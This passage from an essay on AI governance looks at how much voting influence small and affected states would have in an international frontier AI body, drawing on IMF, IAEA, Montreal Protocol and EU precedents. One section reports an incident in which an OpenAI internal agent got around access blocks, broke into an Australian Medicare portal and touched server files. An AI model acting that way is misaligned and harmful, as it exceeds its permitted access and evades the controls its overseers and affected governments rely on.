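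This is a small instance of a general problem. Gelman's *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how a group of voters can raise its own power by forming a bloc, but in doing so lowers the average power of all voters. In Gelman's simple model, the best bloc size for its members is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, which would be about 19 for 193 states.

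The same agreement has a different effect if the states have weighted votes and a proposal needs 51. C, D and E then have 30 votes together, A has 40 and B has 30, so any two of the three can pass a proposal. Each small state's power rises from 3 to 4 out of 16, B's rises from 5 to 8, and A's falls from 11 to 8. Small states could recover some of the influence that weighted voting takes from them, as Luxembourg could through Benelux. But members have to keep to the agreement even when it obliges them to vote against their own wishes.

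#### What the measure is good for

Felsenthal and Machover defend the Banzhaf measure as showing the power that comes from the rules alone. They compare equal voting power with equality before the law, which doesn't mean that everyone will do equally well in court. The measure's focus on the rules is a good reason to use it when drafting a charter, because nobody can know which states will be allies in 20 years, and a rule that suited today's alliances could work badly by then.

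This defence is weaker when a state complains that it has too little influence. If Kenya loses every vote on licences, it gains little from knowing that it would have won some of them if the other members had been different. Sufficiency requires real influence, so checking for it would mean looking at how the members actually vote.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose also considered the influence of citizens whose governments vote on their behalf. A citizen of India could affect an international decision by changing the majority opinion in India, which could then change the decision through India's vote in the international body. Penrose asked how much voting power each government should have for every citizen in the world to have the same indirect influence.

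If each citizen's vote is like an independent coin toss, the chance that one person's vote breaks a tie falls with the square root of the population. In a country with four times as many people, that chance is half as large, so its government needs twice as much voting power to make up for it. Governments should therefore have voting power in proportion to the square root of their populations.

Under the square-root rule, China would have about twice the voting power of the United States, and India about 350 times that of Nauru. If votes were proportional to population, India would have about 121,000 times Nauru's voting power. The square-root rule looks like a principled compromise between treating states equally and treating people equally.

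The problem with Penrose's rule is that it assumes citizens vote independently. *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* (Kirsch, 2007) shows that a government's fair weight is the expected margin of support for its position among its citizens, meaning the number who agree minus the number who disagree. If 1.4 billion Indians each decided by tossing a coin, the average margin would be only about 30,000 people. In Nauru it would be about 87, and the ratio of the two is about 350, as Penrose's rule requires.

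But national opinion on a serious question rarely splits so evenly, because people in the same country hear the same news, share economic interests and often belong to the same religion. If opinion in both countries typically split 60 to 40, the margins would be about 280 million in India and 2,400 in Nauru, and weights would have to be proportional to population. Kirsch finds that proportional weights are generally right when a shared national bias doesn't weaken as countries get larger. If it does weaken, the fair weights can lie anywhere between the square root of population and full proportionality.

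The available evidence favours weights closer to population. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-toss assumption against results from various American and European elections and rejected it because it predicts too many close results in large electorates. In the data, the chance that one vote decides an election is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so four times as many voters means about a quarter of the chance. Votes in proportion to population would then be basically fair to citizens, and the square-root rule would give large states too few votes.

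These were elections, so they don't show how governments would vote on a compute limit. Kirsch's calculation also assumes that each government knows what most of its people want and votes accordingly, and that opinion in one country is independent of opinion in another. Neither assumption is safe for frontier AI, because many governments don't answer to voters, few have asked their citizens about training licences, and a serious accident could alarm people in every country at once. Negotiators might still choose the square root because both large and small states could accept it, but that choice would rest more on political convenience than on Penrose's mathematics.

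### Influence outside the vote

Members can vote only on the proposals in front of them, so the state or official who drafts a proposal has influence that vote counts don't measure. Suppose there is no compute limit, most members want a low one, and the drafter proposes one so high that it would stop only one developer. Members may accept it if the only alternative is no limit. Chairs have some of the same influence. In the UN Security Council, the presidency rotates among members, and the president has some control over the agenda and the order of votes on amendments.

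Expertise matters more for AI than for many other subjects. To vote sensibly on a licence, a government has to judge whether a company's tests show that a model is safe. Few governments outside the leading AI states employ enough people who can do this. A government without them can vote, but it has to rely on the company or another government to explain what it is voting on.

The size of a delegation has a similar effect. If the agency held six working groups on the same morning, a state with two diplomats would miss four of them. Ypi reports that poor members of the WTO have this problem even though each has one vote. The states that attended the working groups have often settled most of a text by the time it reaches the full membership.

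Small states can share the work by forming coalitions. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India and Singapore, and coalitions of countries in the global South, could affect AI governance more than most researchers assume. They point to international rules on medicines, where developing countries argued that public health should come before patents. They also see sources of influence within the AI industry, since some of these countries could host the computers that train advanced models, and some supply workers whose ratings of models' answers help developers improve the models' behaviour. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from past negotiations is an analogy. Most affected states also have neither large data centres nor a large AI workforce.

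A trusted mediator can also have influence without votes. In 1965 France began to boycott the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, who was president of the Council, kept the governments talking. At meetings in Luxembourg in 1966 he proposed that whenever a decision threatened a member's vital interests, they keep negotiating until they found a solution acceptable to all. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, this gave every member an informal veto. Luxembourg helped to create this practice even though its own vote couldn't change any decision on a Commission proposal. Its influence depended on Werner's good relations with the other governments, which a charter can hardly guarantee.

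#### Aid for members of the Security Council

Powerful states can also reward or punish the way others vote. The best evidence comes from the ten elected members of the Security Council, who have no veto. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, including those of all five permanent members if no one abstains. In that case, an elected member's vote changes the outcome in 84 of the 16,384 possible combinations of the other members' votes, or about one in 195. By this measure, known as the Banzhaf measure, other states should have little reason to pay much for an elected member's vote.

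In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) tested whether developing countries receive more aid while they serve on the Council. Using data from 1946 to 2001, they compared each country's American aid during its time on the Council with what it received in other years, allowing for changes in total aid over time and for regional trends. On average, a country's aid from the United States rose by 59 per cent while it was on the Council. Its aid from the UN rose by about 8 per cent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

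This correlation might arise only because a seat on the Council draws attention to a poor country's needs, so Kuziemko and Werker looked at when the aid arrived. It rose in the year a country won its seat and fell back soon after its term ended, although the country's needs presumably hadn't disappeared. They also ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the years with the fewest mentions and nearly 170 per cent more in the years with the most. Countries seek their seats years in advance and can't predict a war, so luck mostly determined which of them served in those years.

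The size of the effect is uncertain. When Kuziemko and Werker also controlled for income per person, which reduced their sample by more than a quarter, the estimated increase in busy years fell to about 110 per cent. States can also use punishment to influence votes. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the Gulf War of 1991.

Kuziemko and Werker showed that members received more money but not that they changed their votes in return. Later researchers have confirmed that Council members receive more aid and have found a similar pattern in loans from international institutions. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* adds data on how members voted between 1960 and 2015. It argues that the United States rewards friendly governments openly with its own aid, and rewards governments that the American public distrusts through IMF loans.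 In the data, allies that voted with the United States received more American aid, while less friendly states that did so received IMF loans. This comes closer to showing that governments traded votes for money, though a government that agrees with the United States on other matters might have voted the same way without payment.

#### Buying a vote in an AI body

In a frontier AI body, a leading state could offer chips or access to its models instead of aid. Such a deal can greatly affect the other members. Suppose that in the five-state agency with equal votes, A can always count on C's vote. A's voting power doubles, from 6 to 12 out of 16. C's falls to zero, though C receives something in return. The voting power of B, D and E falls from 6 to 4 each, and they receive nothing.

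An equal vote is still worth having when states sell their votes, because a state without one has nothing to sell. But the government may spend the payment on itself, while its people and neighbours bear the risks of a bad licensing decision.

A secret ballot would make such deals harder to enforce, because the buyer couldn't check how the seller had voted. Felsenthal and Machover make the same point about agreements between voters. But secrecy would also prevent citizens from finding out whether their own government had voted to license a dangerous training run, and money might still influence the vote. The General Assembly elects members of the Security Council by secret ballot, and *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win. The aid may simply make donors popular rather than buy votes, but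 poor states still can't afford to give as much.

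## Which states are affected, and how much influence is enough?

A charter that guaranteed every affected state enough influence would have to define both "affected" and "enough". Philosophers have long debated the first term when discussing the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle applies across borders. If a factory poisons a river, people downstream have a complaint against whoever approved the factory, even if they live in another country.

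In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal describe governance as democratic to the extent that those affected have a direct or indirect say on equal terms. They conclude that the people affected by AI should decide the goals of AI governance together. They object to judging proposals only by results, such as less bias or more economic growth, because this ignores who chose the goals. An affected state could therefore claim a say in which dangers a frontier AI body's compute limits should address, as well as a vote on each licence.

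Erman and Furendal write about people, so applying their principle to states is an inference. They call an actor a "democratic agent" only if others have authorised it to decide for them, either by electing it or through a body they elected. AI companies fail this test because they represent only themselves. Many governments would also fail it, and those governments' votes would give their people no real say.

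The phrase "on equal terms" also sets a higher standard than a sufficiency requirement does. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) uses looser wording. It argues that the affected public should have a say, through open consultation or representatives, and that this might require political equality. A guaranteed minimum could satisfy the looser version.

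### Who counts as affected

There are at least four ways to decide which states should have a say:

- Actual effects: a state has a say if the decision in fact changes the lives of its people.
- Possible effects: a state has a say if any result of the vote could change them.
- Subjection to the rule: a state has a say if it has to obey the decision.
- Stakes: a state has more influence the more it stands to gain or lose.

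The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the version based on actual effects is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who can vote.

If states should vote only on decisions that affect them, the list of voters can be wrong whether or not it includes a particular state. Suppose 19 states, not including Kenya, vote on a licence for a model that criminals would use against Kenya's hospitals. The licence passes by 10 to 9 and the hospitals are attacked, so Kenya should have had a vote. But if Kenya had voted, it would have voted no, and the licence would have failed on a 10–10 tie. Kenya would then have been unaffected, so it shouldn't have had a vote.

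We can say the refusal affected Kenya by preventing the attacks only if we count possible effects, because those attacks never happened. Goodin counted such effects and gave a say to anyone whom any possible result could affect. He accepted that almost everyone would then have a vote on almost everything.

Giving a say only to states that must obey a rule avoids the circularity, because the rule's text usually settles whom it binds. But it would exclude Kenya, the state with the most to fear, from the vote on the licence. It also makes who gets a say depend on how the treaty is worded. Only the United States would qualify if the treaty required it alone to stop unlicensed training, but even Nauru, which has no large data centres, would qualify if the treaty required this of every member.

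The four versions give different answers for different decisions.

| Basis for a say | Licence for a training run in Texas | Release of a model in Southeast Asia only | Inspection of a data centre in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effects | Nobody knows until after the run | Nobody knows until after the release, but probably states in the region | The United States, and any state that suffers if inspectors miss a danger |
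| Possible effects | All states | States in the region, and others if the model can act across borders | All states, if the data centre could train a dangerous model |
| Subjection to the rule | The United States | States in the region | The United States |
| Stakes | All states, in unequal amounts | Mostly states in the region | Disputed, since the United States risks its secrets and others risk their safety |

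The inspection is the hardest of the three. The United States could refuse every inspection if only the state that must obey had a say. But if every possibly affected state had an equal vote, rivals of the United States could order inspections to spy on American companies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with a similar conflict in its rules for surprise inspections. When one member demands an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither of the two states can take part in that vote. The inspected state can still negotiate how much the inspectors see, to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. A large stake in a decision is therefore a good reason to hear a state, but it can also be a reason not to let that state vote on its own case.

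### The Medicare portal

Australia learned in 2026 that a state can be affected by a frontier developer it doesn't host. OpenAI was using an internal agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Williams (2026) reconstructs the events in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why some reports give that date.

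The known damage was small. Australia's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent did read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file there. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the agent had got around blocks on its access and that OpenAI had taken until 10 September to notify Australia.

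OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. Four weeks later, it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, didn't notice the email until the next day and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness in its system. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived. Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay, and its systems had also failed to detect the breach.

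Nobody could have listed Australia as an affected state beforehand, because an agent with internet access might have broken into a server in almost any country. Only a test based on possible effects would have given Australia a say in the rules for such agents. The breach came from OpenAI's internal use of a model, so a regulator that licensed only public releases would have had no authority over it.

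Australia had little legal protection either. It isn't clear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, another American developer, acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

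The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 for a safety regulator that can fine developers. The standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and would cover development as well as deployment. A parliamentary committee also wants independent experts inside the leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee recommended that companies give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in the country.

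These plans give Australia some influence without an international vote, because developers want Australian customers and may want to build data centres in the country. Nauru could make the same demands, but a developer would lose very little by staying out of such a small market. Two states equally exposed to a foreign agent can therefore need different amounts of help from an international body to reach the same influence.

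### If every state is affected

If a training run could harm people anywhere, every state is possibly affected and the test no longer excludes anyone. Any other result would be hard to justify for membership of the body and for votes on its general rules, because a state should not have to prove that it will be harmed before it can help set the limits.

Individual decisions are different, because many uses of AI have mostly local effects. Tallberg and colleagues mention two automated systems that governments used on their own residents. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme issued 400,000 welfare debts that the government later had to cancel. A Dutch algorithm led the government to wrongly demand that tens of thousands of families repay child benefits, which pushed them into poverty. Neither system was a frontier model, but a frontier model used for the same task could make similar errors, and Kenya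 would have no obvious claim to a vote on that use.

Even when a decision affects every state, the stakes differ. For example, a cyberattack is more likely where hospitals run on old software. In *Minding the AI Power Gap*, Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023) argue that some of the worst consequences of poorly regulated AI will fall on the 6.7 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. But they oppose licences for AI models, because these would protect large developers from new competitors. A poor country could therefore lose a lot if a licence is granted, but also if it is refused.

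In 2010 the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are equal. Suppose ten states vote on whether to license an AI model. The state that hosts the developer would gain 50 units of well-being, six states would gain 1 each from cheaper services, and three would lose 30 each because the model can break into their hospitals' computer systems. With equal votes, the licence passes by 7 to 3, although the total losses of 90 exceed the total gains of 56. If votes are proportional to stakes, it fails by 90 to 56.

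If the host instead stood to gain 100, it would hold 100 of the 196 votes and could approve the licence alone, while hospitals in three countries remained exposed. Proportional influence can therefore favour the leading AI states as much as any formula based on capability, and it guarantees no state a minimum. It also requires someone to compare American profits with Kenyan lives, and gives every government a reason to exaggerate its stake.

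Stakes are more useful for deciding when a state needs extra protection. Every state could be a member with a basic say, and those facing an unusually serious risk from a particular decision could have stronger rights over it. Erman and Furendal (2022), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that fairness concerns how the benefits and burdens of AI are distributed, so a state could have a serious stake in how the benefits are shared even if no model threatened its hospitals.

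### Five standards for "enough"

A charter could define enough influence in at least five ways.

| Standard | What it protects | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A seat and a right to be heard, with reasons given | A state's chance to warn the others and learn why they disagree | Compare the state's objections with the written reasons |
| Some chance of changing an outcome | A state against having a vote that can never matter | Look for at least one combination of the others' votes in which it decides |
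| A set minimum of voting power | A state against having a vote that almost never matters | Calculate its voting power after every change of members or weights |
| The power to block together with a few similarly placed states | Small groups that face the same danger | Count how many of them it takes to stop a licence |
| A veto over grave harm to oneself | A state against the worst outcomes, even if it stands alone | Have someone judge how likely and how serious the harm is |

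Article 31 of the UN Charter is a precedent for the right to be heard. It lets a state without a seat on the Security Council join a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that state's interests "specially affected". But the Council can listen and then do what it had already planned. A duty to give reasons helps a little, because a reviewer can tell whether the reasons address the objection. Australia had less say than this over the Medicare portal, because it didn't know for twelve weeks that there was anything to discuss.

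Requiring only that each state have some chance of changing an outcome is too weak a standard for votes. Suppose 193 states had one vote each, decisions needed a two-thirds majority, and every state voted by coin toss. Each state's vote would then change the outcome of about one decision in 865,000, which would meet the standard but give states little reason to be satisfied.

A set minimum of voting power can give perverse results, although it looks more demanding. Suppose the charter required each state's vote to decide the result in at least one in 50 of the possible combinations of the other states' votes. A simple majority rule with equal votes would easily meet this requirement. Unanimity would fall far short, because a state's vote changes the result only if all 192 others vote yes. Yet under unanimity any state can block any licence. A charter meant to protect states from reckless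 licences should therefore set the minimum for blocking power alone. Even then, states in a persistent minority could have the required voting power, as calculated, and still lose every vote.

If any five states that faced the same serious danger could block a licence, they wouldn't need to persuade a majority that was safe from it. A government with a frivolous objection would still have to find four others to share it. Ordinary voting rules offer less protection, since blocking a two-thirds decision among 193 states takes 65 votes. But a five-state rule wouldn't protect a state whose danger is unique, such as the loss of a language that no other country speaks. It can also fail if the developer's host country pays one of the five to change sides, and it can't stop training that is allowed by default.

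A veto over grave harm would protect a state that is alone in its objection, but it could easily paralyse the body. If each of 193 states had an independent 1 per cent chance of claiming grave harm from a given licence, at least one would do so 86 per cent of the time.

European experience suggests that governments stretch such claims. In 1985 West Germany used the European Economic Community's informal veto for vital interests to stop a cut of less than 2 per cent in grain prices. Britain had tried the same over farm prices in 1982, but the other members outvoted it because they thought its real complaint was about the budget. Such a veto is too strong if each state decides when it applies, but if the majority decides, a state may lose it when it needs it.

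An individual veto is also easiest to justify when a model would be released in the state's own market, but it is least necessary there because a state with a working legal system can already ban the model. A state can't ban a training run abroad, but almost every other state could claim to face the same danger from it. For licences, it therefore seems better to give every member a right to be heard, and blocking power to small groups that face a serious common risk, than to give each state a veto.

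### Who decides disputed claims

Someone would have to decide which states faced a serious enough risk to use the stronger rights. If each state judged its own claim, too many would qualify. The developer usually knows the most about its model, but it has an interest in getting the licence. Erman and Furendal warn that AI companies already have influence because others trust them to judge what counts as evidence about AI. Leaving the decision to the members, as Article 31 leaves it to the Security Council, would let a majority exclude states it expected to vote against it.

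An independent panel would be safer. Erman and Furendal point out that states have given the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor humanitarian law, and they think non-state bodies with moral or perhaps scientific authority could one day have a similar role in AI. A frontier AI body could appoint a panel of technical and legal experts, exclude nationals of the claimant state and the developer's host state from each case, and require the panel to publish its decision by a fixed date.

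This is still partly circular, because somebody has to choose the panel. The best available answer is that states would accept the procedure when they ratified the treaty, before they knew which claims they would later make or oppose. A weak state might accept a bad procedure because it had no better offer, so every member should at least have an equal part in appointing the panel.

The panel should also apply a stricter test for stronger rights. Hearing a state that turns out to be unaffected wastes little time, so a plausible account of how harm might reach it should be enough to get a hearing. Wrongly letting five states stop a licence could do far more harm, so the panel should ask them for evidence of a specific and serious danger. The developer will hold much of that evidence. If it refuses to share its test results, the panel should presume that the danger is real.

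A state also has to know about a danger before it can make a claim. Australia couldn't have brought a claim to such a panel until 10 September 2026, because OpenAI hadn't told it what the agent had done. The charter would therefore need to require developers to report such incidents promptly to the governments concerned, as Australia now plans to require in its own law.

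## Rules that guarantee a minimum

International charters covering lending, nuclear energy, refrigerants and the seabed have included minimum guarantees for states since the 1940s. Some reserve seats on a council, others give every state the same number of votes on top of an unequal allocation, and others let a group of states block decisions that the rest support. None of these bodies regulates AI, but their founding texts and past decisions give a fairly good idea of how much each kind of guarantee helps a small or poor state.

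### Reserved seats at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a 35-seat Board of Governors. Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has none of the ten, the Board also designates that region's most advanced member, which brings the total to 13. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa have four each, Eastern Europe has three, the Middle East and South Asia region has two, and the Far East region and the South East Asia and the Pacific region have one each. Regions in Africa and Asia share the other two.

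Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides most questions. If all 35 vote, the 22 elected states can pass or block such a decision by themselves, but the 13 designated states can't. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so any 12 members can block it.

In September 2026 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against the resolution but could not block it, because they have no veto on the Board. The third vote against came from Niger, whose election to the Board the IAEA (2025) had announced a year earlier. The remaining member didn't vote because it was behind on its dues (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

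Niger's vote counted as much as China's, but only because Niger had a seat at the time. The Statute guarantees seats to regions, and in practice each regional group decides whose turn it is. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's (2026) history of the negotiations over the Board, Pakistan pointed out in 1977 that members from Africa and from the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average for a turn, compared with less than six elsewhere.

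Mayhew also describes how one part of the guarantee, which was only an informal understanding, failed. In 1957 the states of Africa and the Middle East expected a second elected seat because the negotiators had privately agreed to it, but their candidate, Morocco, lost the election. The General Conference again elected no African country in 1961 or 1962, so the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote. Some governors called this "second-class membership". The problem eased only in 1963, when an amendment to the Statute gave the region three seats.

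Twelve members belong to no regional group, so they can't be elected, and no group has a duty to admit them. Kazakhstan tried for about 30 years to join one. In 2025 it announced that it would stand against the Philippines for a Far East seat despite not belonging to the group, and the group then admitted it. Israel's case is harder, because Arab members said in 1998 that they could accept any reform except one that placed Israel in their region before there was peace in the Middle East.

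The members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43 seats and to assign every state to a region, but the amendment still isn't in force. Two-thirds of the members must accept it, and that number rises as states join, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, when only 68 had accepted. Ninety per cent of those voting must also confirm a list of which states belong to each region. If founders leave a guaranteed minimum to a later amendment, it may therefore never take effect.

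### Basic votes at the IMF

At the IMF, as Petróczy explains, each member has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its financial quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Nauru's quota earns it 28 votes, and about 1,450 basic votes bring its total to roughly 1,480. The United States has about 831,000 votes in total. Basic votes reduce the ratio of US votes to Nauru's from almost 30,000 to 1 to about 560 to 1.

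In 1944 the IMF's founders gave each member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11 per cent of all votes. That number stayed fixed while quotas grew, so by the 2000s basic votes were only about 2 per cent of the total, even though the IMF had four times as many members. Blau calls this kind of guarantee an absolute minimum, and he would expect other states' gains to dilute it, as they did. A reform that took effect in 2011 made the minimum relative by fixing basic votes at 5.502 per cent of all votes, divided equally among the members. A general rise in quotas can therefore no longer reduce their share.

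The same charter protects the United States much better than it protects Nauru. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a package that moved votes towards China, India and other growing economies. Part of the package amended the charter, which requires acceptance by three-fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes. The US Congress didn't agree until December 2015, so for five years one member held up a change that most others had accepted. The countries of sub-Saharan Africa together have only about 5 per cent of the votes, far short of the 15 per cent or so they would need to block an amendment.

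Small states are better placed under the other half of the amendment rule, which counts members. If 77 of the IMF's 191 members refuse an amendment, it fails, however few votes they have. The charter also protects each state individually, since the IMF can't change a member's quota without that member's consent. Nauru could veto a cut to its own quota, though it couldn't stop its share of the total from falling if other members' quotas rose.

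### Equal weight for two groups

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), part of the World Bank Group, insures foreign investors against political risks such as expropriation. Its founding convention of 1985 divides the members into two categories, roughly rich and developing countries. Every member received 177 membership votes plus one vote per share. For the first three years, if either category had less than 40 per cent of the votes, its members would get enough extra votes to reach that level. According to Forethought, MIGA has since added parity votes that give the two categories equal totals.

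Giving every state the same number of extra votes can equalize the totals of two groups if the group with fewer votes has more members. Suppose 25 rich states hold 6,000 votes in total and 150 poor states hold 3,500. If every state gets 20 more, each group has 6,500. No state loses votes, although each rich state's share of the total falls.

MIGA's members approved a capital increase of about $850 million in 1999. A capital increase needs two-thirds of all votes, from members that hold at least 55 per cent of the shares. Votes are split evenly between the rich and poor categories, so even a united category needs a third of the other's votes. The rich members can also block an increase because they own most of the shares. Each poor state has its own membership votes, but the rules give equal voting power to the two categories rather than to individual states.

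#### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is closer to AI regulation because its members vote on binding limits. Under the original rule, they could tighten a limit on an existing substance by a two-thirds majority if the states in favour accounted for at least half of world consumption of the chemicals. The largest consumers could therefore block tighter limits on their own consumption if they voted together.

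An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced that condition. The parties must first try for consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including separate majorities of the developing parties and of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, usually six months after formal notice and without ratification. In 2007 the parties used this procedure to move the phase-out date for HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, from 2040 to 2030 in developing countries. They agreed by consensus, without a vote, but each group knew it could have blocked the change.

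The separate majority protects developing countries less than it seems to. The Protocol has about 150 developing parties and 50 others. If all 200 vote, any 67 can block a decision under the two-thirds rule, but 75 developing parties must vote against it to deny it a majority in their group, so the developing countries could block decisions without the separate majority. The richer group does gain from it, because 25 of its members can now stop a limit that 175 parties support.

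Poor countries got more from the other terms of the agreement. They had ten years longer to meet the first limits, and the richer parties pay into a fund that covers the extra costs. If the promised money or technology doesn't arrive, a developing country can give notice that it can't comply. The other parties then can't start the non-compliance procedure against it until they have met to consider the problem. A single state can use this right even if every other developing country disagrees.

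### Double majorities

Under the 1994 founding instrument of the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects in developing countries, a decision put to a formal vote in the GEF's Council needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating states and of states that have given 60 per cent of the contributions. This rule was a compromise between donors, who wanted a body run like the World Bank, and developing countries, which wanted one run like the UN. With 186 participants, 75 states can block a decision even if none of them has contributed anything. A few large donors can also block one if together they have given more than 40 per cent of the money.

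In 2005 the Council adopted a formula for dividing grants among countries, based partly on their past performance. The United States had pressed for it, and many developing countries disliked it. Those countries together had more than enough votes to block the formula, but they joined the consensus. Countries that can block a decision can't use that power to make donors contribute, and a donor that doesn't get its way can give less next time.

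The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states vote on laws, counts both states and population. Most laws proposed by the European Commission need the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Any 13 states can therefore block a law, and the 13 smallest have only about a tenth of the population. Large states can also block a law on population, but only if at least four states oppose it, so Germany, France and Italy, with about 47 per cent of the population, can't do so without a fourth.

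In September 2015 the Council decided to move 120,000 asylum seekers from the countries where they had arrived to other member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Four states were enough to block a decision under the clause on numbers, but these four had only about a tenth of the population, so the decision bound them. The double majority protected neither the principle each of them cared about nor their control over who settled on their territory. It protects small states that can find twelve others to vote with them, but it does not guarantee protection to each small state.

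### Chambers at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its 36-member Council has four chambers. Three have four seats each, one for large consumers of the minerals found there, one for the largest investors in seabed mining, and one for major exporters of the same minerals from land. The developing countries among the other 24 members form the fourth. UNCLOS Debate, a website on the law of the sea, traces this approach to a 1970 proposal by the Nixon administration and describes it as a way to protect minorities while each state keeps one vote.

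Under the seabed mining agreement adopted by the UN General Assembly (1994), if members can't reach consensus, an ordinary decision of substance needs two-thirds of those voting and must be "not opposed by a majority in any one of the chambers", in the text reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library. A decision can therefore pass without a chamber's approval, for example when a four-member chamber splits two against two. This rule is more permissive than the one in Forethought's survey, which describes the chambers as groups that must all vote in favour.

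Three states in one of the small chambers can therefore block what the other 33 want, but one state can't. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* makes this point about the United States, which isn't a member. Every Council member does have a veto over decisions that require consensus, including the rules for mining and the sharing of its proceeds.

#### Refusing a licence

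The Agreement reverses the burden when a company applies for a contract. If the Authority's expert commission recommends approval, the Council must approve unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to refuse. If the Council does nothing, approval normally follows after 60 days. The rule above uses the same chambers and lets three investor states stop a decision. Here, two of the four can save a contract, because a two-two split in their chamber isn't a majority for refusal.

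In July 2011 the Council approved an exploration contract for a company sponsored by Nauru. Nauru could get approval without winning over a chamber of larger countries, because it needed only a favourable recommendation and no overwhelming majority against it. The site also came from areas that the Authority reserves for developing countries, so the poor states' guarantee was partly one of access to the resource.

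States outside the Council have some protection too. Wolfrum (1995) notes that many questions require two of the Authority's organs to act, one proposing and the other deciding. On these questions, the Assembly, which includes every member, can return a recommendation it doesn't accept. The Council must then reconsider it in light of the Assembly's views, but may submit much the same proposal again.

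### When a state disagrees with its group

A voting rule can give a developing country no influence while giving developing countries a great deal. The table separates the two.

| Body | Floor for a group | Floor for a single state |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | Seats for each region | A turn, if a regional group admits the state |
| IMF | Any members with more than 15 per cent of the votes can block major decisions | Basic votes, and no change to its quota without its consent |
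| MIGA | Half the votes for each category | Membership votes |
| Montreal Protocol | A majority of either group can block | Protection from the non-compliance procedure while its case is pending |
| GEF Council | More than 40 per cent of the participants can block | One vote in the count of participants |
| EU Council | 13 states can block | One vote in the count of states |
| Seabed Council | A majority of a chamber can block most decisions | A veto on a few subjects, but only for Council members |

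The group floors work well when members of a group want roughly the same thing. Exporters of copper and nickel all lose if seabed mining lowers prices, so any three of them are likely to defend the fourth. The interests of "developing countries" vary much more. The category includes both oil exporters and islands threatened by rising seas, and on AI it would include India, which has a large software industry, along with states that have hardly any.

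It also matters whether a group's representative can split its members' votes. Nauru shares an executive director at the IMF with South Korea, Australia and a dozen other states. The director must cast all their votes together, so Nauru's basic votes may count towards a position that Nauru opposes. At the GEF, a Council member who represents several states can cast their votes separately. This has no drawback and lets a dissenting state's vote reflect its position, although the state still needs many others to block a decision.

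Drafters who want to guarantee each state a minimum have fewer options. They can require a state's consent to a particular decision, as the IMF does for changes to a member's quota. They can let any small group of states block a decision, whatever region or chamber those states belong to. Or they can give each state rights that don't depend on votes.

### What the rules might look like for AI

The versions below are illustrations with invented numbers.

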